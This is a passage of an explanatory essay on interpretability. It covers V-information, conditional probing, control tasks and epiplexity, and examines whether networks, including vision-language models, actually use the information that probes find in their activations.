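*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used to extract knowledge from another model can supply that knowledge itself. The paper studies methods in which one language model receives another's activations and answers questions about them in words. To find out which model's knowledge the answers contained, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. The reading model, which had never seen the biographies, got every question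 wrong. They then trained the reading model on the same kind of material, and with one of the two methods it answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly on average. But the average was 27 per cent when the activations came from a target model that had never learned about these people, so the reading model needed only a name from the activations to supply the rest itself.

An observer who knows fruit would learn from an apple unit that the object is an apple, then add that apples grow on trees. Lorenzo allowed for observers with some previous knowledge, and one could compare such an observer's answers with and without the component. But "grows on trees" would still count as information from the component, because the observer couldn't have given that answer without first learning which object it was. It is better to test the observer on objects that its training did not cover, as Oneata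 and colleagues did. The observer then can't rely on a memorized answer about apples, though it can still apply any general rule it learned from the other objects.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the idea of a limited observer a mathematical form. They replace the vague limit on effort with a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor f takes the activations a and returns a probability for every possible answer y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer: nothing for a probability of 1, one bit for a half, three bits for an eighth. The uncertainty that remains about the answer Y, called V-entropy, is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve or approach:

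H_V(Y|A) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[a](y)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty for an observer who doesn't see the activations. V-information is the difference:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|A)

A linear probe trained in the usual way searches for this best predictor among all weighted sums followed by a softmax. Xu and colleagues impose one condition on the family, called optional ignorance, which requires that the observer be able to ignore the activations. A linear probe can do so by setting its weights to zero. This condition ensures that V-information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, and a smaller family leaves the observer with at least as much uncertainty.

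Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted messages. Suppose an opponent encrypts plans with RSA, a scheme whose public key anyone may know. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted messages and the plain text have the same mutual information with the plans. For a family of ordinary text-reading programs, the encrypted messages carry almost no V-information about the plans, while the decrypted ones carry a lot, because decryption does work that the programs can't do, even though it adds no facts about the plans.

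The data processing inequality fails here because it assumes an observer who, given one layer, can calculate the next and then use whatever rule works there. If the family V contains only weighted sums, it usually doesn't contain "calculate the next layer, then take a weighted sum", because a layer does more than add. An observer who reads the later layer has that calculation already done. The inequality holds again for any family that contains, for every predictor on the later layer, the same predictor with the layer's own calculation in front of it. So usable information can rise from the pixels to the last layer only for observers who can't run the network themselves.

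The information that can be extracted with limited effort may rise or fall with depth, depending on the question. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a linear decoder can reconstruct the small patch of activations entering a convolutional layer from the layer's output. They regard the result as a measure in the style of V-information. In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, the decoder recovered nearly all the variation in the patches entering the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 10 to 40 per cent for the last such layer. Alain and Bengio, using probes, had found that the object's category becomes easier to read with depth. A late layer can therefore be a good source of information about an object's category but a poor one for reconstructing the input from the layer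 below.

V-information is also easier to estimate from a sample than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error for any family of predictors of limited complexity. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many photographs halve it. It is loose for complicated families, which can fit chance patterns in the sample.

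### Two pixels and an edge

The smallest useful example is a picture of two pixels, x1 and x2. Each is independently 1 (white) or 0 (black) with equal probability. The label Y is 1 if the pixels differ, meaning there is an edge between them, and 0 if they are the same. The two pixels together determine the label, so their mutual information with it is one bit.

Now suppose the observer is a logistic predictor. It calculates a score s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and gives the label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It needs high scores for the two pictures with an edge and low scores for the two without. The scores for the pictures with an edge are w1 + b and w2 + b, and those for the pictures without one are b and w1 + w2 + b. Both pairs add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, whatever the weights, so the predictor can't raise one pair's total without raising the other's. Confidence in a wrong answer adds more to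 the penalty than equal confidence in the right answer takes away, so the average penalty is lowest when every picture gets a probability of one half. That penalty is one bit, the same as without seeing the pictures, so the V-information is zero.

A network can include a unit h that is 1 when both pixels are 1 and 0 otherwise. The unit adds the pixels, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. If the observer can use x1, x2 and h, the score 10·(x1 + x2 − 2h) − 5 is +5 for both pictures with an edge and −5 for both without. The observer then gives the right label a probability of 99.3 per cent every time, and the average penalty is 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the penalty as close to zero as one likes, so the three numbers together carry one bit of V-information.

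On its own, h provides much less information. A quarter of the time h is 1, which rules out an edge. Otherwise three pictures remain, two of them with an edge, and the uncertainty is 0.918 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, so h alone provides 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits.

The label is readable because of h, but a researcher who ranked components by what a probe can read from each one separately would give h a low score and both pixels zero. Comparing the observer's uncertainty about the label with and without h, when the pixels are available in both cases, shows h's contribution.

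### What a component adds

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended V-information in this way. If B is a baseline that the observer already has, the component A adds

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, A)

To estimate how much usable information a component adds to a baseline, one trains one probe on the baseline and the component, trains another on the baseline with zeros in place of the component, and subtracts the first probe's loss from the second's. In the edge example, H_V(Y|x1, x2) is 1 and H_V(Y|x1, x2, h) is 0, so h adds one bit. An observer with unlimited computing power gains nothing from h because it can already work out the label from x1 and x2.

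| What the observer reads | Bits for an unlimited observer | Bits for a logistic predictor |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |
| h | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| x1, x2 and h | 1 | 1 |
| h, when it already has x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h, when it already has x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 |

How much information h adds depends on what the observer already has. If the observer starts with h, the pixels add the remaining 0.69 bits, but if it starts with the pixels, h adds all the information. Neither order is the correct one, so a claim that a component contributes a given number of bits is incomplete unless it states what the observer had before.

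The older method probes the baseline and the component separately, then subtracts the baseline's score from the component's. For h this gives 0.31 − 0, which misses most of its contribution. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case of the same mistake in language models. They probed for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using the model's first layer as the baseline, where each word still has the same activations in every sentence. In ELMo, the older method gave the next layer 0.20 bits beyond the baseline and the one after it 0.16. When each layer's probe also received the baseline, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The deeper layer had kept nearly all the information that context adds, though it had lost some of what the word alone reveals. In RoBERTa, a larger model with twelve layers above the first, the information that context adds also persisted into much deeper layers than the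 older method had suggested.

The same formula handles overlapping questions. If the baseline includes the answers so far, each new question is credited only with the information it adds. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses conditional V-information to check whether one feature of a dataset makes the rest unnecessary. In a collection of tweets sorted into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither, the full text gave a small language model 0.649 bits about the category, and a list of offensive words gave it 0.563. The rest of the wording added less than 0.1 bits. A similar test on PASCAL's horse photographs, with the copyright tag as the baseline, could have shown how much information about the label the rest of the picture added.

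### Choosing the predictor family

Every figure in the last column of the table depends on the choice of logistic predictors. A slightly more capable predictor that could multiply the two pixels would get the full bit from them, and h would give it nothing more. The choice of predictor family matters as much in a real network, and researchers disagree about which to use.

Some researchers prefer simple probes, so that success reflects the activations rather than the probe, while others prefer the most powerful probe available because a weak one underestimates the information present. But the most powerful probe comes close to measuring mutual information, and by that measure the pixels already contain at least as much information about the object as any later layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) suggest in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same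 form as the component that reads the activations. They tested this on language models, where attention heads are the only components that combine information from several words. Their probe was an attention head with newly trained weights, used to recover the grammatical structure of a sentence. In BERT, a widely studied language model, it extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about that structure. A more restricted probe of the type used in earlier work extracted only 23.

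Applied to a vision transformer, their principle gives different answers for different layers. After the last layer, a matrix followed by a softmax reads the class token, so a linear probe has exactly the right form there. In the middle layers, attention steps and MLPs read the activations, and a linear probe may miss information that they could use. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* describes what looks like an example. Linear probes read objects and their typical colours only weakly from some vision encoders that had been trained further as part of a vision-language model, but read them well again from activations inside the language model. Since the language model gets its information about the image from the encoder, the encoder must have carried this information in a form that the linear probes couldn't read well. The researchers used only linear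 probes to keep results comparable, and acknowledge that a nonlinear probe might have found more.

When a language model reads the encoder's output, that model is the natural observer. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (De Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method that is close to a working question count. The method gives the model a fixed question about an object in a picture, such as "Is this object hanging?", and calculates how small changes in the object's visual activations would change the answer. Averaging these sensitivities over a few pictures produces a linear probe that needs no labelled answers, because the model's own response serves as the reference.

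The test covered 570 attributes, each a yes/no question. With 16 examples, the new probe was right 73.7 per cent of the time, an ordinary trained linear probe 69.6 per cent, and the full model 83.0 per cent. These accuracies are modest for an observer who is supposed to answer confidently. If "yes" and "no" were equally common and equally often wrong, 73.7 per cent would amount to 0.17 bits per question and 83.0 per cent to 0.34, so the new probe's linear approximation would get about half as much information as the full model.

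The ordinary probe did better than the model on one kind of question, choosing among four names for an object, where it was right 86.8 per cent of the time and the model 82.3 per cent. A separately trained probe can evidently extract information that the network's own reader does not turn into an answer. That information counts as part of what the encoder makes available, but not as part of what the whole system can tell about the apple.

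Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of predictor family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes something. On this view, "Layer nine carries 0.8 bits about apples for a linear predictor" is a claim about the form of the code as well as the amount of information. It is also sensible to check whether a comparison holds for other families. Spiridonov and colleagues did this for the difference between trained and random layers by adding small nonlinear networks of increasing width to their linear decoder. The larger decoders recovered more information, but the sign of the difference stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases.

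Even with a well-chosen family, V-information measures only how well the best predictor performs, not how many examples it takes to find that predictor. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) account for both by counting the bits needed to transmit the probe and the labels. On this measure, a layer from which a probe learns "apple" after ten photographs scores better than one that requires ten thousand, even if the finished probes are equally accurate.

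### Control tasks and untrained networks

The control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measure how much of a probe's success could come from the probe's own learning. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can get these labels right on new sentences only by identifying each word and applying the label it learned for that word.

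A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, which measures memorising. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a gain of a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty on the control. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered the control score to 80.6 and barely lowered the real one. Dropout, the usual method of keeping probes simple, did not reliably help. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still presents the gap between the two scores as a standard check.

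Studies of vision have borrowed the idea in a weaker form, using random labels. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports poor scores for probes on a vision-language model after the pictures' labels were randomly shuffled. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a powerful probe that judges whether a video is physically plausible fell to near chance after training on random labels. But if each picture or video gets its own random label, a probe can learn nothing that helps with new ones, so even a probe with a huge memory will score at chance. The result rules out leaks between training and test material but reveals little about how much the probe can memorise.

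A closer counterpart for the apple example would give each kind of object an arbitrary answer, such as "yes" for apples, mugs and shoes and "no" for pears and bricks, and test the probe on new photographs of the same kinds of object. If the probe did as well on these arbitrary answers as on "grows on trees", it could be succeeding on "grows on trees" by recognising the object and remembering the answer.

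The gap between the scores can be hard to interpret, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike any real language task because its best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that queries a language model with a prompt. It scored 74.5 per cent on the control task, only 19.8 points below its real score. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They concluded that the control score can't be attributed to the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word make any labelling of words easier to learn. Similarly, a layer that separates apples from pears very well will help a probe learn even arbitrary answers about them, so a high control score can partly reflect how well the layer distinguishes objects.

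The other common check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Mutual information is often the same with random weights as with trained ones, but V-information usually differs, and the difference shows how much training has increased the information this kind of probe can extract. Pimentel and colleagues used a probe to recover most of a sentence's structure from a trained BERT network, but could not do so from an untrained one.

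An untrained network doesn't provide a baseline of zero, though. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined the dimensions along which networks arrange objects. The more widely untrained networks shared a dimension, the better it predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (a correlation of 0.67). The correlation was only 0.06 for activity in a visual area of the macaque brain, compared with 0.74 for trained networks. According to the paper, the networks' structure and regularities in the images may explain the link with people's choices. Some of the information a probe finds about apples may therefore be present before training.

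Random weights also differ from trained ones in many ways. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers to separate the effects of these differences. For example, when they made the units of a random layer active as rarely as those of the trained layer, their decoder tended to recover less of the input. The overall comparison between trained and random layers gave different results for different network designs. A gap between trained and random layers shows that training changed what the observer can read, but further experiments are needed to find out which change was responsible.

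### Epiplexity

To measure V-information, someone must first choose a question. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a task-independent measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from a body of data.

Imagine sending someone a large collection of photographs in as few bits as possible. You can send a program that captures the regularities in the pictures, followed by whatever the program can't predict. A longer program may save bits in the second part. Among the programs P that run within a time limit T, Finzi and colleagues take the one with the smallest total:

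P* = the program that minimises |P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Here X is the whole collection and |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. A long string of 0101… has little of either. The output of a good random number generator has almost no epiplexity but a lot of time-bounded entropy. A short program produced it, but the observer does not have enough time to find that program.

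Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the program's length by training neural networks. In the simpler of their two methods, they record the network's prediction error on each new batch of data and add up how far it lies above the final error. The sum is near zero for random data, because the error never falls, and small for simple data, because the error drops at once. A long, steady fall gives a large sum and means that the network is storing a lot of structure in its weights. The researchers used their more rigorous method to compare equal amounts of text, chess games and small photographs. Text had the most epiplexity and the photographs had the least, since over 99 per cent of the photographs' information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values.

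Like V-information, epiplexity depends on the observer, and computation can increase it. In an experiment with chess games, networks had to predict either the final position from the moves or the moves from the final position. The second task is harder and had higher epiplexity, and networks trained on it were later better at judging which player was ahead.

Finzi and colleagues stress that the measure counts structure "irrespective of its content", and that this structure may or may not be relevant to a given task. A million photographs of orchards and a million photographs of brickwork could require programs of the same length, and the length would not be enough to tell which set the network had used to learn about apples. The measure also describes data relative to an observer, so it doesn't attribute the structure to any particular layer or unit of a trained network.

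For cases like image classification, where only the label matters, Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version as the length of the best program for predicting labels from images. The program could also be given activations instead of images. Predicting "apple" would presumably take a much shorter program from the last layer than from pixels, because the network has already done most of the computation. This would be close to what Voita and Titov measure and could help to compare layers, but it would concern apples only because the researcher had picked "apple" as the label.

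## Whether the system uses the information

A probe is never part of the network it examines. Even the attention head that Pimentel and colleagues used as a probe had newly trained weights, so it could pick up information that BERT's own heads don't use. Bits and question counts therefore measure what an outside observer could learn about apples from a component, but the network may not use that information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Vision transformers seem prone to this because each layer adds its results to the incoming lists instead of replacing them, so what layer two computes can still be present in layer twelve.

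### A unit that nothing reads

The two-pixel picture, with the unit h that is 1 only when both pixels are white, is the smallest example of the problem. If the network produces the label itself, it outputs 1, for an edge, when x1 + x2 − 2h exceeds 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | h | x1 + x2 − 2h | Output | Output with h set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
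| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting h to 0 is an ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component to see what the system can no longer do. The network still gets three of the four cases right, but it now reports an edge between two white pixels, so it must have been using h to rule that edge out.

We can next add a unit k that always has the same value as h but is not connected to the output. A probe can read as much from k as from h, so a researcher using only probes could not tell which of the two the network uses. But setting k to zero changes none of the four outputs.

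Ablation can also mislead. If the network subtracted either 2h or 2k, whichever was larger, zeroing one of the units would change nothing, although zeroing both would bring back the mistake. A component can also matter for reasons unrelated to the information it carries. For example, a unit's value might be 10.2 for apples and 10 for everything else, and later layers might need the 10 to keep their scores in range. Zeroing this unit would ruin the labels for pears and bricks too, even if no later layer responded to the difference of 0.2.

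Giving the component the value it has for a different picture is more informative. Replacing 10.2 with 10 would change nothing in that network, which correctly indicates that the network doesn't use the unit to detect apples. In the two-pixel network, copying h = 1 from the picture with two white pixels into a run with one white and one black pixel gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the output changes to 0, the label for two white pixels.

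### Information, use and error

Philosophers of cognitive science ask the same question about brains, and some of them reserve the word "representation" for information that a system uses. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for when a component of a network represents a property. Its activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also ties representation to the information a system uses to perform its tasks. Harding and Shea both want correct representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails.

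Unlike information in Dretske's sense, a representation can be false. If a wax apple puts a unit into the state that real apples normally produce, and the later layers respond as usual by returning "apple", we can explain the wrong label by saying that the unit misrepresented the object.

The explanation works only if the unit stands for apples. If it stands for shiny, round things with a stalk, it responded correctly to the wax apple, and the mistake occurred later in the network. A philosopher's post on LessWrong, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, distinguishes the vehicle, which is whatever inside the network does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. Whether a model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Ablation helps to find the vehicle but can leave open what it represents. The training history may help, since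 training adjusted the later weights to suit what the unit responded to in the training photographs. But if none of those photographs showed wax fruit, they fit both descriptions.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the condition about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention misrepresentation. It also objects that criteria tied to a particular task make claims about representation less general. The first objection may be right as philosophy, but the condition is useful in practice because it suggests an experiment. A researcher can put a component into the wrong state and check whether the system makes the corresponding mistake, as the two-pixel network did when it received the wrong value of h. In an undisturbed run, h always matches the pixels because the network calculates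 it from them, but it can still be wrong about the surfaces in front of the camera, for example when glare makes a black tile look white in the picture.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists were using probes before AI researchers made them popular. They train a classifier on patterns of activity in a brain area, and if it can tell whether a person is looking at a face or a house, they often conclude that the area represents faces and houses. This inference relies on the principle that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this principle the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain*. They argue that it is false, and that decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents.

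Decoding can also mislead researchers about how a system encodes information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Six is 110 in binary and 6 in decimal, but a fixed rule connects the two, so a decoder can recover one from the other. Someone who relied on decoding might therefore mistake which of the two a system uses.

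Belinkov and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) give much the same warning about artificial networks. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that interventions can sometimes supply the missing evidence. AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists here, because they can change any activation and run the network again on the same photograph.

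### Go-karts and a sunken map

Flint's search for a physical definition of knowledge also led him to consider how information is used. His earlier attempts could not explain why a model built from camera images is better than a disk full of those images. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, his fourth attempt, Flint (2021) defined knowledge as whatever brings about effective action towards a goal.

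Flint considers a computer that is looking for a satellite and has enough power to send it one message. At the start, the computer has about the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it makes observations, it settles on one position, and by the time it is about to transmit, it will succeed only if the satellite is there. Gaining knowledge has made it depend more on the world being a particular way. Flint sees the same pattern in a person who learns to use a search engine. The skill helps enormously in our world but would do harm in a world where search engines gave false answers.

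This suggests a test that Flint calls kidnapping. The tester lets a system spend time in one environment, moves it without warning to another, and compares its performance there with how it would have done had it started there. The worse it does by comparison, the more knowledge it had gathered about the first environment.

Flint tries the test on three driverless go-karts approaching a right-hand bend, which someone replaces with a left-hand bend at the last moment. The first kart uses a camera to plan its turn, and it takes the new bend badly because it has already begun to steer right. The second drives straight ahead until it bumps into a wall, then corrects its course. It does this whether or not the bend has changed, so by this test it has gathered no knowledge. The third also drives by bumping into walls, but it records everything its sensors pick up on a hard drive. Its mutual information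 with the track is higher than the first kart's, yet the switch doesn't affect its driving either. Like the unit k, the hard drive holds information that the system doesn't use.

A commenter, johnswentworth, offered a related idea from economics. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way. If the smith gets a piece of paper whose symbols vary with the iron's composition, the smith can treat each kind differently. On this view, information removes a constraint on action. The apple unit in a classifier would matter because, without it, the network would have to give apples and some other objects the same label.

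Applying the kidnapping test to a whole vision transformer at once is uninformative. The network reads the pixels only at the start, so if someone replaces the apple photograph with one of a pear after the first layer, the label will always be "apple". The test is informative when applied to one component at a time. As in the exchange of values described for h, that component is given the activation it has for a pear while the rest of the network continues with the apple.

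Flint rejected this definition too, using the example of a ship that makes an accurate map of a coastline and then sinks before anyone can use it. No action ever depends on the map, so the definition implies that no knowledge accumulated on board. But a visitor to the ship would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge just because the ship later sank. Flint concluded that a good definition should recognise knowledge that nobody uses, or explain why that is impossible.

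### Readiness for use

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, explained the ship example by saying that we expect people to be able to read maps, so we count a map as knowledge before we see anyone use it. Readiness for use is then what matters, and it depends on who might read the map as well as on the map itself.

Neither the sunken map nor the unit k affects anything, but the sailors were already able to use the map, while the two-pixel network would need new weights to use k. One could therefore say that a system has information ready for use if, with its present weights, some input would make its output depend on that information. When someone asks a vision-language model what colour the wall is, the fruit bowl in the photograph may have no effect on the answer. If the next question is what is in the bowl, the same information about the fruit can determine the answer, so it was ready for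 use during the first question too. An ImageNet classifier always performs the same task, so information in its activations that can't affect a label isn't ready for use.

This standard is more generous than one that requires actual use in a single task, so it partly meets the complaint that task-based criteria are too narrow. It is also stricter than a question count, under which the network would get credit for everything in k. In practice, the boundary between usable and unusable information is not sharp, because a little further training can make unusable information usable. The boundary also depends on what counts as the system. Developers build vision encoders for other systems to read, so an encoder by itself is like a map, and whether its information is ready for use depends on the language model attached to it.

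### What vision-language models leave unused

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an encoder's information a vision-language model fails to use. They took four encoders (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and one trained on ImageNet labels), each connected to the language model Vicuna by a trained projector, with the encoder's weights unchanged. They then compared the results of reading the encoder's activations directly with the whole model's results on the same task, posed as a multiple-choice question.

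In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and four lettered dots mark points in a second photograph of the same scene, taken from another angle or in different light. For the direct reading, which needed no training, the researchers picked the lettered dot where the encoder's activations were most similar to those at the first dot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv2, including the whole model's percentage when it received a blank image.

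| Task | Read from the encoder | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in another view | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Find the corresponding part of a similar object | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Find the part with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Judge which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match a picture's artistic style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
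| Pick the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

In four of the six tasks, the model did not do meaningfully better with the pictures than with a blank image. Fu and colleagues looked for the information in the rest of the system by applying the same direct reading to the projector and the layers of the language model. Most of it was still there, apart from a drop in the last layer on some tasks. Adding trainable numbers to the prompt hardly helped. The researchers then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million weights each time. In most tasks, training the language model raised accuracy the most, which suggests that the language model had been receiving the information but not using it.

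The comparison is somewhat unfair to the whole model, which has to find the dots and letters in the pictures and interpret the question, whereas the researchers' method starts with the positions of the dots and compares the right patches. Some of the gap is therefore due to work that the researchers did themselves. The training results are better evidence, because they show that the language model could get much more out of the same encoder once its own weights changed. By the standard of readiness, the information was nearly ready for use.

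A model can also answer wrongly because of the form its answer must take. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models did worse when the answer options were coordinates in the picture. This lowered the score of Google's Gemini on photographs by 11.1 percentage points. Five times during the project, a capable model appeared incapable because the scoring program expected its answers in a different form.

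Newer models have closed part of the gap, at least for things that have names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the points in one of these matching tasks by whether they had a common name, as a bicycle's pedal does, or lacked one, like the joint between two tubes of its frame. On named points, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL answered 65.3 per cent correctly when it could reason step by step, close to the 68.6 per cent the researchers got by reading answers directly from its activations. On unnamed points, the figures were 47.9 and 61.6 per cent. The contrast was sharper for drawings. The model was almost always right on familiar shapes such as stars and circles, but it reached only 57.1 per cent on random squiggles, compared with 86.1 per cent for the direct reading.

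Shahgir and colleagues think the models turn what is in the picture into words and then compare the words. When they taught a model made-up names for new shapes, it matched those shapes much better, and training it on the matching task worked better still. If they are right, a vision-language model will make good use of the information that an object is an apple, but may fail to use equally clear information about the pattern of speckles that distinguishes one apple from another.

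The language model can also be the stronger component. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues switched off parts of the attention mechanism in three models with CLIP encoders. They found that, despite the encoder's known weaknesses, CLIP's activations contain information about meaning that the language model can readily use.

Another way to detect unused information is to alter the picture while keeping the question fixed. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested six vision-language models this way, concentrating on cases where altering the picture had little effect on the answer. The answer changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of these cases. Linear probes on each model's own encoder could usually tell the altered pictures from the originals, and their accuracy was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the rate at which answers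 changed. That figure overstates the gap because a probe can be right by chance. If half of the pictures were altered, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, which is already 39 to 48 points above the rate at which answers changed. In other cases, the models responded normally to altered pictures, so they can use such information but don't always do so.

### Seen colour and stored colour

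In some failures, the language model appears to have the right information but answer from memory. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures in which the number of something differed from the familiar number. When two Qwen models gave the familiar number anyway, probes found the true number at some layer in 49.8 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 62.5 per cent for the larger. *Seeing but Not Believing* similarly reports that models often attend to the right part of a picture while giving a wrong answer. Both findings are consistent with models relying on memory over what is in the picture, but neither probes nor attention maps show what the model did with the information.

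In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) went further by intervening. They collected pictures of 575 objects that have a typical colour and changed the colour but not the texture or shading, so a strawberry might be blue. They then asked three vision-language models, each with about 7 billion weights, either what colour *this* strawberry is or what colour *most* strawberries are. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

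| | "This", altered colour | "Most", normal colour | "Most", altered colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The models had information about typical colours in their weights and usually gave the typical colour when the picture matched it. But when the picture showed a blue strawberry, they often answered that most strawberries are blue. In these cases the picture overrode the stored information, the opposite of what happened with the familiar numbers.

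To follow the process, the researchers applied each model's final output step to the activations of its earlier layers. When a model was shown a recoloured object and asked what colour most objects of its kind are, the typical colour tended to lead at first, and the seen colour overtook it in the later layers. The lead changed at least once in 58 per cent of cases for LLaVA-Next, 25 per cent for Qwen2-VL and 11 per cent for Janus-Pro, so the change from one colour to the other is more visible in some models than in others. This technique is also a kind of decoding, since the network never applies its output step to a middle layer.

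For the recoloured pictures, Golovanevsky and colleagues recorded the activations at the last word of each of the two questions, subtracted one set from the other, and averaged the difference over all the objects. Whenever a model had given the wrong colour, they added this average to its activations in a few middle and late layers. Shifting the activations towards the picture changed the answer from the typical colour to the pictured one in 90 to 94 per cent of cases, while shifting them towards memory made the opposite change in only 46 to 57 per cent.

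The researchers averaged the added numbers over hundreds of objects, so the numbers can't have specified blue for the strawberry and another colour for the next object. They could only have influenced which source the model drew on. The model then produced the right colour for each object, which suggests that this colour was available to it even though it had just given the other answer. The experiment doesn't show which component supplied the colour. In LLaVA-Next, adding the numbers greatly increased attention to the image, so the later layers may have taken the colour from there.

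### Changing which object a question is about

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) intervened on the activations that represent particular objects in a picture. Most of their pictures contained a few coloured shapes, such as a red heart and a green triangle. The question came before the picture, so it could affect how the language model processed each shape.

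The researchers first trained linear probes to detect whether a question concerned a given shape. The question "How many shapes are red?", for example, concerns a red heart but not a green triangle. The probes performed at chance in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL and best in the middle and late layers. When the text only described the shapes, or when there was no text, they performed at chance in every layer.

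To find out whether the model uses this mark, Song and colleagues calculated the average difference between a shape's activations when the question concerned it and when it did not. Adding this difference to a shape's activations should make the model treat the shape as part of the question. In one example, the model was asked how many green shapes were in a picture that had only one. After the researchers added the difference to the activations of a blue cross, the model answered "2". Subtracting the difference should have the opposite effect.

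Among questions the model had originally answered correctly, the intervention changed the answer as intended in about 60 per cent of counting questions and almost all yes/no and location questions. Random changes of the same size did worse. They sometimes turned "1" into "0" or "yes" into "no", because destroying the information about a shape is enough to do that, so the researchers avoided changes so large that random ones began to work. A difference calculated for one kind of question usually worked for the others, and differences calculated from the drawings also worked on 100 photographs of ordinary scenes.

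These results come close to meeting all three conditions for representation. The activations carry information about which object the question concerns, the model's answer depends on that information, and putting the mark on the wrong object produces the expected mistake. Adding numbers to activations might still force the model into a state it never reaches by itself, but another experiment reduces this worry because it adds nothing. Song and colleagues froze the activations of the object the question concerned from a certain layer onwards, so that later layers could not change them. The model became less confident in the right colour or shape, even when the freeze began in the last layers, so it normally depends on this late processing. They found a mark for "the question is about this", so a similar experiment on "this is an apple" would still have to find a different direction.

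### Why causal tests need a limit on effort

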